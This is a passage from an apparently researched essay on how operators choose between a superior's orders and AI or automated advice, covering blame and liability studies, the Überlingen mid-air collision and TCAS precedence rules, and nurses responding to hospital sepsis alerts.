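A simple model shows how penalties like these affect the choice. Suppose that the technician's superiors impose a penalty of 10 for mistakenly overriding the AI and 2 for mistakenly following it. Let *p* be the technician's confidence that the AI is wrong. The expected penalties are:

- for overriding the AI, 10(1 − *p*)
- for following the AI, 2*p*

Overriding the monitor has the lower expected penalty only if 10(1 − *p*) < 2*p*, so *p* must exceed 10/12, or about 83 per cent. A technician who is 75 per cent sure that the monitor is wrong will therefore follow it, because the expected penalty is 1.5 for following and 2.5 for overriding.

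If the supervisor orders the technician to override the AI, and disobeying adds 3 to the penalty whatever happens, then following the AI has an expected penalty of 2*p* + 3. The threshold falls to 7/12, or about 58 per cent. The order changes the technician's decision only if their confidence is between 58 and 83 per cent, because a less confident technician still disobeys the supervisor and a more confident one would have overridden the AI anyway.

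The same arithmetic covers some other arrangements:

| Penalties | Technician overrides the AI if confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 for a mistaken override, 2 for mistakenly following the AI | 83% |
| The same, plus 1 for a correct override | 91% |
| Supervisor orders an override, and disobeying costs 3 | 58% |
| The same order, but the supervisor forgives disobedience that proves right | 67% |
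| Supervisor orders the technician to follow the AI, and disobeying costs 3 | Never |

The second row resembles what Kremer's managers did. In the last row, even a technician who is certain the AI is wrong does better by following it, because the penalty is 2 for following it and 3 for disobeying. This will happen wherever an organisation punishes disobedience more heavily than the harm done by obeying.

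An order to override might also reduce the penalty of 10, because the supervisor, like the officer in Owens's example, may share the blame if the override goes wrong. If the supervisor takes half the blame, the threshold falls from 58 to 29 per cent. But it falls only if the technician expects the supervisor to admit having given the order, so the technician has a good reason to want it in writing.

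The numbers are invented, and no experiment has measured how operators weigh the penalty for disobeying a supervisor against the penalty for overriding an AI. The model also leaves out conscience. A technician who would feel terrible about causing a fire might add a personal penalty of 8 for mistakenly ignoring a real danger. If the danger came from following the AI, this would lower the first threshold to 50 per cent. Professional pride could push either way, since a technician proud of knowing bearings may hate deferring to the AI but also hate being publicly wrong about a bearing.

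People also follow rules that nobody enforces. Most participants in the coins task did so at their own expense, although a model based only on penalties predicts that none of them would.

Finally, the technician can often escalate. Suppose calling the plant manager carries a penalty of 1, for annoyance and lost time, and takes the decision out of the technician's hands. Calling then has the lowest expected penalty for anyone between 50 and 90 per cent sure that the AI is wrong, which covers most technicians who have serious doubts.

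### How jurors and the public assign blame

Doctors have to think about courts as well as managers. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2020) asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. When the AI recommended standard care, participants were less inclined to hold the doctor liable for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended nonstandard care, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. An AI that contradicts established practice may therefore leave the doctor without a clearly safe choice.

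Researchers have found a similar effect with radiologists. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) summarises a study in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a diagnosis. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, jurors were less likely to find the radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed with it.

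One likely reason is that jurors treat the AI's output as evidence of how careful the radiologist was. If the AI spotted the abnormality, they know it was possible to spot. A radiologist could avoid this risk by accepting every warning the AI gives, but would then send more healthy patients for further tests. *Medical malpractice and AI*, in Radiology Business, describes a newer study by the same team, which found that jurors' views also depended on how the radiologist used the AI.

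These experiments can't predict the result of a real malpractice case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and receive legal instructions, and most claims never reach a jury. But doctors who expect a jury to blame them for overriding an AI may change their behaviour before anyone sues.

The public seems to give judges less protection. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) describes a judge who grants probation to a repeat drunk driver. The driver then kills a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In different versions, the judge decides alone or receives advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both.

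Agreeing with an algorithm didn't protect the judge from blame. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, respondents blamed one who had agreed with the algorithm about 9 points more on a 100-point scale, and one who had rejected its advice to imprison the driver about 6 points more. The difference between agreeing and disagreeing could easily be due to chance, and a further experiment found no significant differences in average blame.

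Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had given bad advice, but they didn't blame the judge any less. In one of the studies in *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, however, the more people blamed the human or the machine, the less they blamed the other. People may therefore divide a fixed amount of blame in some situations but not in others.

Ozer and colleagues also found some evidence that people blamed the judge more if they thought the judge had let the algorithm decide. But people who trusted experts more put more blame on a judge who rejected the algorithm's advice. Because people can disagree about whether the same decision was prudent or negligent, it is hard for a judge to choose the option that will draw less blame.

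The difference between judges and radiologists may come from what people think each job involves. A radiologist determines whether something is present, while a judge also decides how much risk the public should bear, and people may expect the judge to do that personally. If so, relying on the pump monitor would protect the technician from blame more in deciding whether the bearing is failing than in deciding whether the batch is worth risking the pump. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in other ways.

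### Whether people expect AI to protect them

The psychologist Michael Hay, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that army commanders could use AI to avoid accountability. A commander who trusts their own judgment and gets it wrong may look negligent, while one who follows an AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. Hay gives no data on how commanders' superiors judge them. But commanders could be influenced just by believing that following an AI protects them from blame, and some evidence from courts suggests that decision-makers do believe this.

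*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. A lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 40 per cent more common in marginal cases. According to Ozer and colleagues, Albright's explanation is that judges expect part of the blame for a mistake to fall on the recommendation. The judges may also have taken the recommendation as a sign of what the court system wanted, which would make it more like an instruction than a forecast.

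Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (*Managerial advice-taking*) tested more directly whether people want to be shielded from blame. They asked 143 managers to forecast next year's sales of walking frames, with advice from either a human marketing expert or an AI. They made the advice deliberately bad by using a method that doesn't suit growing sales. Managers earned more for accurate forecasts, but had to write a justification if their forecast was more than 10 per cent out. Some could avoid the justification by leaving the adviser's forecast unchanged.

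| Adviser | Average adjustment, no way to avoid justifying | Average adjustment, could avoid justifying |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| AI | 5.2% | 6.0% |

When a bad forecast came from a human adviser, managers corrected it much less if leaving it alone would spare them from having to justify themselves. The same incentive didn't have this effect when the forecast came from an AI, though managers who thought the AI was socially competent behaved more as they did with the human. Aschauer and colleagues think managers expect their superiors to find a machine less convincing as a scapegoat.

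The groups were small (one had only 23 managers), and the difference between the human and the AI was of borderline statistical significance. If the difference is real, a technician who mainly wants someone to blame would prefer the supervisor's order to the monitor's advice. An order from a boss should be an even better excuse than advice from the marketing expert in the experiment, who was not anyone's boss.

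Managers may also be wrong about what their superiors will accept. In a laboratory experiment, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022, *Hiding Behind Machines*) found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to another person. Delegating a decision differs from taking advice, so the two results don't directly conflict, but they suggest that people who want to avoid blame could underrate machines as protection.

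### Calling the AI an employee

How an organisation describes its AI can also affect who feels responsible. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23 per cent of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

In the experiment that followed, managers had 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. The documents were the same for everyone, but the researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

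Among the 813 managers analysed, the label had no significant average effect on any main outcome, but it had a clear effect on managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. The last column of the table below adds the estimated effect to the average for the AI tool.

| Outcome in organisations that list AI agents | AI tool | AI employee |
|---|---|---|
| Review accuracy (F1 score, from 0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
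| Errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Managers who asked for further review | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

Wiles and colleagues describe the first row as a 16 per cent fall in error catching, but it measures the F1 score, which combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their flags that were real errors. Both got worse. The third row shows a 44 per cent rise in requests for further review. The human-employee label had no comparable effects, so managers weren't just treating ALEX-3 like a human employee.

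The extra requests for review may have been sensible. Managers were rewarded for requesting a review if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and penalised for it if they had caught most. Since the average manager caught well under half, asking was usually the right choice, and managers in these organisations chose more appropriately when the drafts came from an "AI employee". They reviewed those drafts less well, but seem to have responded reasonably by asking for review more often.

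These effects are tentative because they come from a subgroup that probably had only about 60 managers for each label. The evidence is weaker for the shift in responsibility than for the other changes. Managers also had to divide 100 points of responsibility, so any points they gave to the AI left fewer for others.

Besides the label, the descriptions differed in how long the system had been in use. Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. Some in the AI-employee group may have checked less carefully because they assumed that a system in use for six months had proved reliable.

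Giving responsibility to an AI is a problem because nobody can discipline it. One manager told the researchers that when an AI makes a mistake, "it's not on you as a human, it's on the technology," but the organisation, a court or a regulator may disagree. The AI in the experiment, ALEX-3, was the manager's subordinate, so the experiment doesn't show what people do when an AI contradicts someone above them. It does suggest that a supervisor who thinks of the pump monitor as a colleague might check its alarms less carefully before backing them.

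### When penalising overrides makes sense

There is a good argument for discouraging overrides when people usually make things worse by overriding, even though Kremer's managers look unreasonable. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. A court that discouraged overrides might get better decisions from them.

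The AI's overall accuracy isn't enough to justify penalising operators who override it, however. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and the operator overrides it in ten. If seven of the overrides are correct, the total rises to 94 correct decisions, but if only three are correct, it falls to 86. The AI is equally accurate in both cases, but a penalty makes sense only in the second. The organisation therefore needs to know how often its operators are right when they override the AI.

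A penalty for overriding the AI raises the confidence an operator needs before acting, so it should first discourage overrides based on weak hunches. This helps only if more confident operators are right more often. The penalty can do serious harm when operators have information that the AI lacks, such as that someone has just replaced a bearing. The managers in Kremer's study penalised overrides that they knew tended to help them, so managers may not reserve the penalty for cases where it is useful.

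Penalties could also make operators less attentive. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people who oversee an AI have more reason to stop checking its work as it improves. A penalty for overriding the AI gives them another reason, because they have little to gain from looking for errors they will be punished for correcting. The organisation would then see fewer overrides and might conclude that the AI was making fewer mistakes.

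Rewarding people for thinking independently can lead them to game the system. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which compares incentives for people working with AI advice, found that participants did this under static incentives, at the expense of performance, while dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved results. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) likewise reports that pressure to perform improved decisions made with AI, so accountability doesn't have to make people defer blindly.

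The effects of reward and blame depend largely on what people are accountable for. Kremer and his colleagues recommend helping managers assess the reasons for an override, especially when it draws on knowledge that is hard to put into words. Under this approach, a technician who ignored the monitor because of a repair logged that afternoon would keep the bonus even if the new bearing failed. A technician who ignored it on a whim could lose the bonus even if the pump ran until morning.

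## Accidents and near misses in aviation and air defence

Airline pilots have faced conflicting instructions from a superior and an automated system, a conflict that no laboratory has staged. On the night of 1 July 2002, near the German town of Überlingen, a pilot's superior in the next seat told him to descend. About two seconds later, an automated system told him to climb. He descended, and his aircraft hit another, killing all 71 people on board the two. Researchers cannot rerun an accident with one factor changed, but these operators were professionals acting under real orders, and recorders captured what they said and did almost to the second.

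### How two aircraft get opposite advisories

Both aircraft carried TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and it calculates the time left before the closest approach:

time left = distance / closing speed

According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the collision avoidance system (TCAS) gives a traffic advisory at high altitude when two aircraft are less than 48 seconds from their closest approach. This advisory only tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory, which follows at 35 seconds. Near Überlingen, the resolution advisories came when the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which left 36 seconds.

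If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. The system assumes that each pilot will react within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. That leaves about 30 seconds of manoeuvring. If the aircraft start at the same height, and one crew descends as instructed, the gap depends on the other crew (ignoring the few seconds each aircraft needs to reach its full rate):

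| The other crew | Vertical gap after 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Climbs as instructed | 1,500 feet |
| Stays level | 750 feet |
| Descends at the same rate | None |

A crew that goes the wrong way is more dangerous than one that does nothing, because it cancels the other crew's manoeuvre as well as its own, and the other crew may not find out in time.

TCAS can reverse both advisories, but only under strict conditions, because frequent reversals would make pilots distrust it. One condition was that the aircraft had already moved more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, according to *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency. The two aircraft descended almost side by side, so TCAS never reversed the advisories.

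### Fifty seconds near Überlingen

A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev was flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. A DHL Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. Both planes were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles, and air traffic controllers in Zurich were handling both.

The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and he was occupied with a late arrival at a nearby airport. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone line and the visual conflict warning on his radar screen. Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to phone him.

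In the Tupolev, a commander was flying from the left seat, supervised by an instructor in the right seat who was the airline's chief pilot. The airline's documents named the commander as the pilot in command, but the aviation ministry's documents named the instructor, and the BFU agreed with the ministry. The copilot, normally second in the chain of command, sat behind them and had no duties on this flight.

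The times below are in UTC, two hours behind local time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews get a traffic advisory. |
| 21:34:49 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic. |
| 21:34:54 | Before the controller finishes, the instructor says "Descend!" |
| 21:34:56 | The commander pushes the nose down. At the same moment, TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend. |
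| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot to descend. |
| 21:34:59 | The copilot says that "it" is telling them to climb. The instructor replies, "He is guiding us down." The copilot asks, "Descend?" |
| 21:35:02 | The commander pulls back on the controls, and the descent stops getting steeper. |
| 21:35:03 | The controller, who has had no reply, repeats the order. |
| 21:35:05 | The commander pushes forward again. |
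| 21:35:07 | The instructor acknowledges the controller's order. |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend faster. |
| 21:35:13 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew that the other aircraft is ahead to the right at 36,000 feet. It is to the left and already lower. |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent by radio. The controller doesn't hear. |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS tells the Tupolev crew to climb faster. The copilot repeats that it is telling them to climb. |
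| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

Crews were in principle bound by the controller's instructions, although he was not their superior. The instructor was the commander's superior, but he was twelve years younger and had about 3,600 fewer flying hours. His order to descend added the authority of the airline's own hierarchy to the controller's instruction. TCAS and a copilot with no formal role were on the other side.

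The commander may have wavered. When he pulled back on the control column at 21:35:02, he may have been reacting late to the advisory or to the copilot's remark, but the BFU thinks he was only adjusting the rate of descent. If he did have doubts, he acted on them for about three seconds, and the controller repeated the order during that time.

The timing of the instructions may have mattered as much as anyone's authority. BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller hadn't spoken first. By the time the advisory came, the instructor had stated his decision aloud and the commander had begun to descend, so obeying TCAS would have meant reversing the manoeuvre and contradicting the chief pilot. BFU describes a steep authority gradient in the cockpit and calls the instructor's decision autocratic. The copilot probably understood TCAS well, but he never told the others they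 had to follow it.

The BFU suggests three reasons for the instructor's choice but does not decide between them. He may have had great trust in controllers, doubted that TCAS allowed him to depart from a controller's instruction, or not known that the other crew would normally receive the opposite advisory.

The last possibility is that the crew's problem was lack of information more than obedience to the controller. The controller gave a true reason for his order, the crossing traffic, but the same traffic had triggered the advisory, so the reason didn't help the crew choose between the two instructions. They needed to know that the Boeing was descending, but the controller couldn't have told them because his radar didn't show the descent until eight seconds before the collision. Even when an operator asks a supervisor for a reason and gets an honest and relevant one, it can be based on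 outdated information.

### No safe way to stop

When Milgram's two experimenters disagreed in Experiment 15, participants could safely stop giving shocks while they asked who was in charge. The Tupolev's crew had no safe way to pause. The controller and TCAS had both just detected a conflict at their altitude, and if both crews had stayed level while they worked out whom to obey, the aircraft would probably have collided.

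The Tupolev's passengers might have lived if its crew had stayed at 36,000 feet, because the Boeing descended more than 1,000 feet before the impact and would have passed underneath. But the crew didn't know the Boeing would descend, and they had already started down themselves.

The crew also couldn't escalate the conflict, because nobody with authority over both the controller and TCAS was within reach. The BFU argues that checking an advisory with the controller would defeat the advisory's purpose, because it might use up the time left to avoid a collision. Looking out of the window couldn't settle the matter either. The crew had seen the Boeing's lights, but at night and at that height, pilots can't reliably judge another aircraft's altitude or path until the last few seconds.

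The Tupolev's pilots presumably wanted whichever manoeuvre would keep them alive. Neither climbing nor descending would have got them out of an unpleasant task, so a wish for permission to stop can't explain what they did, though it may explain Experiment 15.

### What the manuals said

The crew might have chosen differently if they had known a clear precedence rule. Several documents covered the subject, and they conflicted:

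| Document | What it told pilots |
|---|---|
| Technical standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | Pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a resolution advisory. |
| ICAO's operating procedures | Pilots keep full authority to use their best judgement in resolving a conflict. |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | TCAS is a "backup" to air traffic control, but pilots must follow an advisory that conflicts with a controller's clearance, except in an emergency. |
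| Tupolev manual | Carrying out controllers' instructions correctly is among the most important ways to avoid a collision. Manoeuvring against an advisory is prohibited. |
| Boeing operator's manual | Pilots should never manoeuvre against an advisory, and may disregard one only if they have identified the other aircraft and clearly don't need to change course. |
| Guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities | If a controller and an advisory conflict, the pilot should follow the advisory. |

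The European guidance addressed the crew's question most directly, but it had no legal force for either airline. ICAO's clearest warning was in a volume of mainly technical specifications, where pilots were unlikely to look. The Tupolev manual also titled its table of responses to advisories "Recommendation to the crew". The designers had intended pilots to follow the advisory, but the manual presented it partly as advice, which made the difference between command and advice a practical problem in this cockpit.

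The BFU found two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft safely apart, and the Tupolev's crew manoeuvred against the TCAS advisory. The BFU also blamed the incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, and management in Zurich, which had for years tolerated having only one controller at work during quiet periods of the night.

The FAA's account seems too generous to the Tupolev's crew in saying that both crews followed the procedures they had been taught. The Tupolev crew's manual prohibited what they did, though it also encouraged them to put the controller first. The accident also doesn't show that the Boeing's crew was better trained to handle conflicting instructions. No controller told them to climb, so they never faced a conflict, and their simulator training hadn't included one.

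### The warning from Japan

Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines aircraft had nearly collided in much the same way. On 31 January 2001, a Boeing 747 was climbing out of Tokyo while a DC-10 approached from South Korea. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed that their paths would cross but ordered the 747, instead of the DC-10, to descend. The 747's crew then received a TCAS advisory to climb, and the DC-10's crew received one to descend. According to The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001), the 747's pilot kept descending. The DC-10's crew followed their advisory, so both aircraft were descending towards the same place.

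The Japanese investigators found that the two aircraft passed 20 to 60 metres apart vertically and 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally. Fullbrook (2002), in *Study into near-miss in January 2001 convinces investigators*, credits the DC-10's pilot with preventing the collision, while the aviation safety site SKYbrary, in *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, credits the 747's crew. The 747's violent manoeuvre injured 100 people on board. The incident happened in daylight, so the pilots probably had a better chance of judging the danger by eye than the crews near Überlingen had.

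In both cases the controller spoke just before TCAS issued its advisory, and the pilot, who had begun to follow the controller's instruction, continued to do so. This may be a common pattern, because a controller who notices a conflict late is likely to intervene at about the same time as TCAS, which issues advisories only in the last 35 seconds before a possible collision. Two cases can't show how often this happens, or how often pilots in the same position abandon the controller's instruction and nobody hears about it.

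The Japanese investigators asked for international rules to give advisories priority over controllers' instructions. Their report came out in July 2002, eleven days after the collision near Überlingen.

### Giving the advisory priority

In October 2002, BFU similarly recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. According to *TCAS Trouble* (Shieff, 2020), the current rule requires pilots to follow the advisory unless something more dangerous, such as terrain or a stall, threatens the aircraft.

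Under the rule, pilots follow the TCAS advisory instead of judging which source is more likely to be right. BFU justifies this by arguing that the pilot ultimately remains responsible for the aircraft but "has no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give". A pilot who follows the advisory also protects the other crew, who may be relying on the pilot to do so.

Even before the collision, ICAO's procedures barred controllers from changing an aircraft's path once its pilot had reported following a TCAS advisory. Controllers were also no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. But both rules depended on the pilot's radio call. The Boeing's crew made theirs 23 seconds after the advisory, and it didn't get through, so the controller never knew that he was contradicting TCAS. BFU recommended that ICAO develop a way to send advisories to controllers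 automatically.

Two decades after the collision, pilots still often failed to follow the advisories. Researchers at EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, examined a year of radar data from the continent's busiest airspace for *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022). They compared each aircraft's vertical speed 8, 12 and 16 seconds into an advisory with what the advisory required, leaving out advisories that had ended by then and those they couldn't assess.

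| Response | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 20% |
| Advisories assessed | 1,032 | 875 | 706 |

The figures from the first column became well known. IFALPA and IFATCA, the international associations of pilots and controllers, quoted them in a joint notice, *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, and called the trend alarming. But the eight-second limit is strict, and a pilot can narrowly miss it while doing everything right. A pilot in level flight who takes the permitted five seconds to react, then changes vertical speed as gently as the standard procedure assumes, reaches 1,500 feet a minute after 8.1 seconds. Many of the "opposite" responses may also have been late ones, by crews who were still climbing or descending when they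 should have levelled off.

The results are worse for plain instructions to climb or descend, the kind both crews received near Überlingen. Pilots followed only 22 per cent of climb advisories correctly after 8 seconds and 21 per cent after 12. For descend advisories, the figures were 25 and 31 per cent. The later figures may be somewhat too low, because an advisory ends once the danger has passed, and crews who respond well may no longer have an active advisory to be counted.

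These figures don't show how many pilots followed a controller instead of TCAS. Michalski and Drozdowski didn't study why pilots failed to comply, and radar data doesn't record what controllers told them. Some pilots may have seen the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. This is a common explanation for poor compliance at low altitude, but it is less plausible higher up, where pilots also disregarded advisories. Most of the encounters were also less delicate than the one near Überlingen, because only one aircraft received an advisory in 84 per cent of them.

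Poor training and confusing wording may also explain non-compliance. According to SKYbrary's summary of a pilot survey, *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 per cent of pilots involved in cases of non-compliance had received no TCAS training in the previous five years. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes an Airbus pilot who was told to "adjust vertical speed" while climbing and responded by climbing much faster. The current version of TCAS uses "level off" instead. Pilots who misunderstand an instruction may appear on radar to be disobeying it when they are trying to comply.

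Manufacturers have also made aircraft less dependent on the pilot's response. Airbus offers one function that prevents some advisories in congested airspace. Another helps crews follow the remaining advisories through the autopilot and the flight director, which displays steering guidance. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, the A380 and A350 can carry out the required climb or descent without pilot action. Airbus introduced this automation partly because it feared pilots would react slowly or wrongly.

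The Tupolev's commander would have had to stop descending to follow TCAS, whereas a pilot whose autopilot is already flying the manoeuvre must intervene to follow the controller. If that pilot hesitates, the aircraft follows the advisory. The pilot's role is then to monitor the manoeuvre and recognise the rare cases that justify an override, such as when it would stall the aircraft. Automation should make compliance more reliable, but the size of the improvement can't be determined from the EUROCONTROL figures, because their comparison of aircraft types doesn't include the A380 or A350.

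### Correct warnings that crews didn't use

The crew of Garuda Indonesia Flight 200 could have safely abandoned their landing, whereas the pilots near Überlingen had no real options except to climb or descend. On 7 March 2007, the captain of the Boeing 737 approached Yogyakarta much too fast and too steeply. The ground-proximity warning system sounded 15 alerts and warnings, and the copilot called for the captain to abandon the landing. The captain continued, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught fire. Twenty-one of the 140 people on board died.

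Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that the captain had become fixated on landing. If so, he may hardly have taken in the warnings, let alone weighed them against his own authority. Rank better explains the copilot's inaction. The airline's policy required him to take control in such a situation, but he didn't, even though the warning system supported doing so. The committee also found no evidence that the airline had trained its pilots in a simulator to respond to these warnings. The captain's seniority, the copilot's inexperience with the procedure, or both may therefore have held him back.

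On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, the crew of the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly tracked the airliner climbing along a commercial route, but no one used this data to challenge the decision to fire. Instead, crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship.

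The crew in effect rejected the correct output, but probably not knowingly. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, suggested that stress had led them to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack they expected. The captain relied on the crew's reports. He couldn't choose between Aegis and his crew if he didn't know that they disagreed, so a rule giving the system priority would have helped him little unless somebody had first compared the reports with the display.

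The captain also had no obviously safe default, since firing could kill civilians and waiting could let an attacker hit the ship. The year before, Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on another American ship, USS Stark, whose crew hadn't fired at the approaching aircraft. But unlike the danger to the Tupolev, the danger to the captain's ship wasn't real, and waiting would have been harmless.

### The limits of accident evidence

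Investigators know that the aircraft collided, which can make the right choice look more obvious than it was. The Tupolev's instructor had only a few seconds to decide, with an urgent order from the controller and a manual that favoured controllers. The BFU acknowledges that his decision was understandable from his point of view. Its belief that the crew would have followed TCAS without the controller's earlier order is reasonable, but it is a judgement about something that didn't happen.

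An accident's apparent cause also depends on where an investigator starts the timeline. The BFU's timeline of events in the cockpits begins less than 14 minutes before the collision. Johnson (2004), in *Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report*, started a new timeline when the controllers came on duty, almost four hours before the collision, but decided that even this was too late and put more emphasis on poor preparation for the maintenance work in Zurich. On that view, the crew's choice between conflicting instructions was the last stage of a failure that managers could have prevented days earlier.

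Selection bias is a bigger problem for anyone trying to work out which source operators should follow. Suppose crews disregard 100 warnings, 95 of them false. If the other five lead to crashes, every crash report will describe a crew that ignored a correct warning. Even accurate reports would then give a badly distorted idea of how often crews were right to disregard warnings. All the other cases described here involve a correct machine, partly because the subject is crews who went against one. But in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor caused an automated system to push the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it.

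The EUROCONTROL figures avoid some of this bias because they include encounters that ended safely, but they lack the cockpit conversations that make accident reports so informative. To learn how often crews defer to rank over a correct advisory, researchers would need both kinds of data for a large sample of ordinary flights.

All these machines were also much simpler than present AI systems. TCAS performs one narrow task, applying fixed thresholds to a few measurements and choosing from a short list of vertical manoeuvres. Engineers can specify in advance when it should take priority and test it against simulated encounters. An AI system that advises on a whole plant or a patient's treatment has no such short list, and it may produce a persuasive explanation for a mistake. Its operators may also have relevant information that the system lacks, whereas a pilot rarely does in the last 35 seconds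 before a collision.

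## Conflicts observed in hospitals and workplaces

Nurses often have information about a patient that the hospital's software lacks. They can see how someone walks, answers questions or looks compared with an hour ago, and little of that reaches the electronic record. They also work under doctors, senior nurses and written protocols, so a nurse who thinks the software is wrong may have to challenge a superior or a protocol as well.

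Several of the conflicts nurses have described involve sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It can develop within hours, no single test confirms it, and early treatment is critical, so many American hospitals run software that scans patients' records and warns staff about possible cases. A warning alone is only an estimate, and staff can ignore it. *The Stakes of Uncertainty* (Elish, 2018) mentions an earlier warning system at Duke University's hospitals, where nurses dismissed 63.4 per cent of the alerts. Many of those dismissals may have been correct. Dismissing an alert is more serious when a protocol or a superior requires a response, because the nurse is then disobeying an instruction.

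### A nurse who refused

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping out in the emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's electronic system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who directs the other nurses on a shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room at once, check her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

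Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, which meant her kidneys weren't working well enough. He warned that her body might not cope with the usual volume of fluids, which could collect in her lungs. The charge nurse insisted, citing the alert, and Hart refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine instead, which would raise her blood pressure without adding fluid.

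A rule about whether the supervisor or the AI takes precedence would not have helped Hart, because the supervisor backed the AI. Asking the charge nurse for a reason would not have helped either, because the reason was the alert itself. Both instructions to give fluids therefore rested on a single source of evidence.

The woman may well have had sepsis, as the alert indicated. Hart objected to the protocol's treatment for sepsis, which suited most patients but, in his view, could have killed her. A more accurate sepsis model would not have solved this problem.

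The physician's order supports Hart's judgment but doesn't prove that the fluids would have harmed the patient, who never received them. A hospital spokesperson declined to discuss the case but said the hospital regards AI as "one of the many tools that supports, not supersedes" its staff's expertise. The article quotes neither the charge nurse nor the physician.

### A nurse who complied

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed a sepsis alert she was sure was wrong. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, she thought the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. She said hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol for flagged patients unless a physician approved an exception, and that she could face discipline if she wrongly overrode the alert. She said of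 such alerts, "I can't know why. I just have to do it." She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

The medical center described its rules differently. It said that taking blood after an alert was recommended but not required, and that nurses did not face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they did something "blatantly against standards of care". It also said that a nurse who felt strongly that a step made no sense for a patient should use clinical judgment and contact the physician.

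In both versions the nurse contacts a physician, but in the medical center's she consults one while exercising her own judgment, and in Beebe's she needs permission. The written policy may have differed from what managers on the ward enforced, or Beebe may have misunderstood it. Her belief about the rule matters more than its wording for predicting what she would do. The same was true of the Tupolev's crew, whose manuals gave conflicting instructions.

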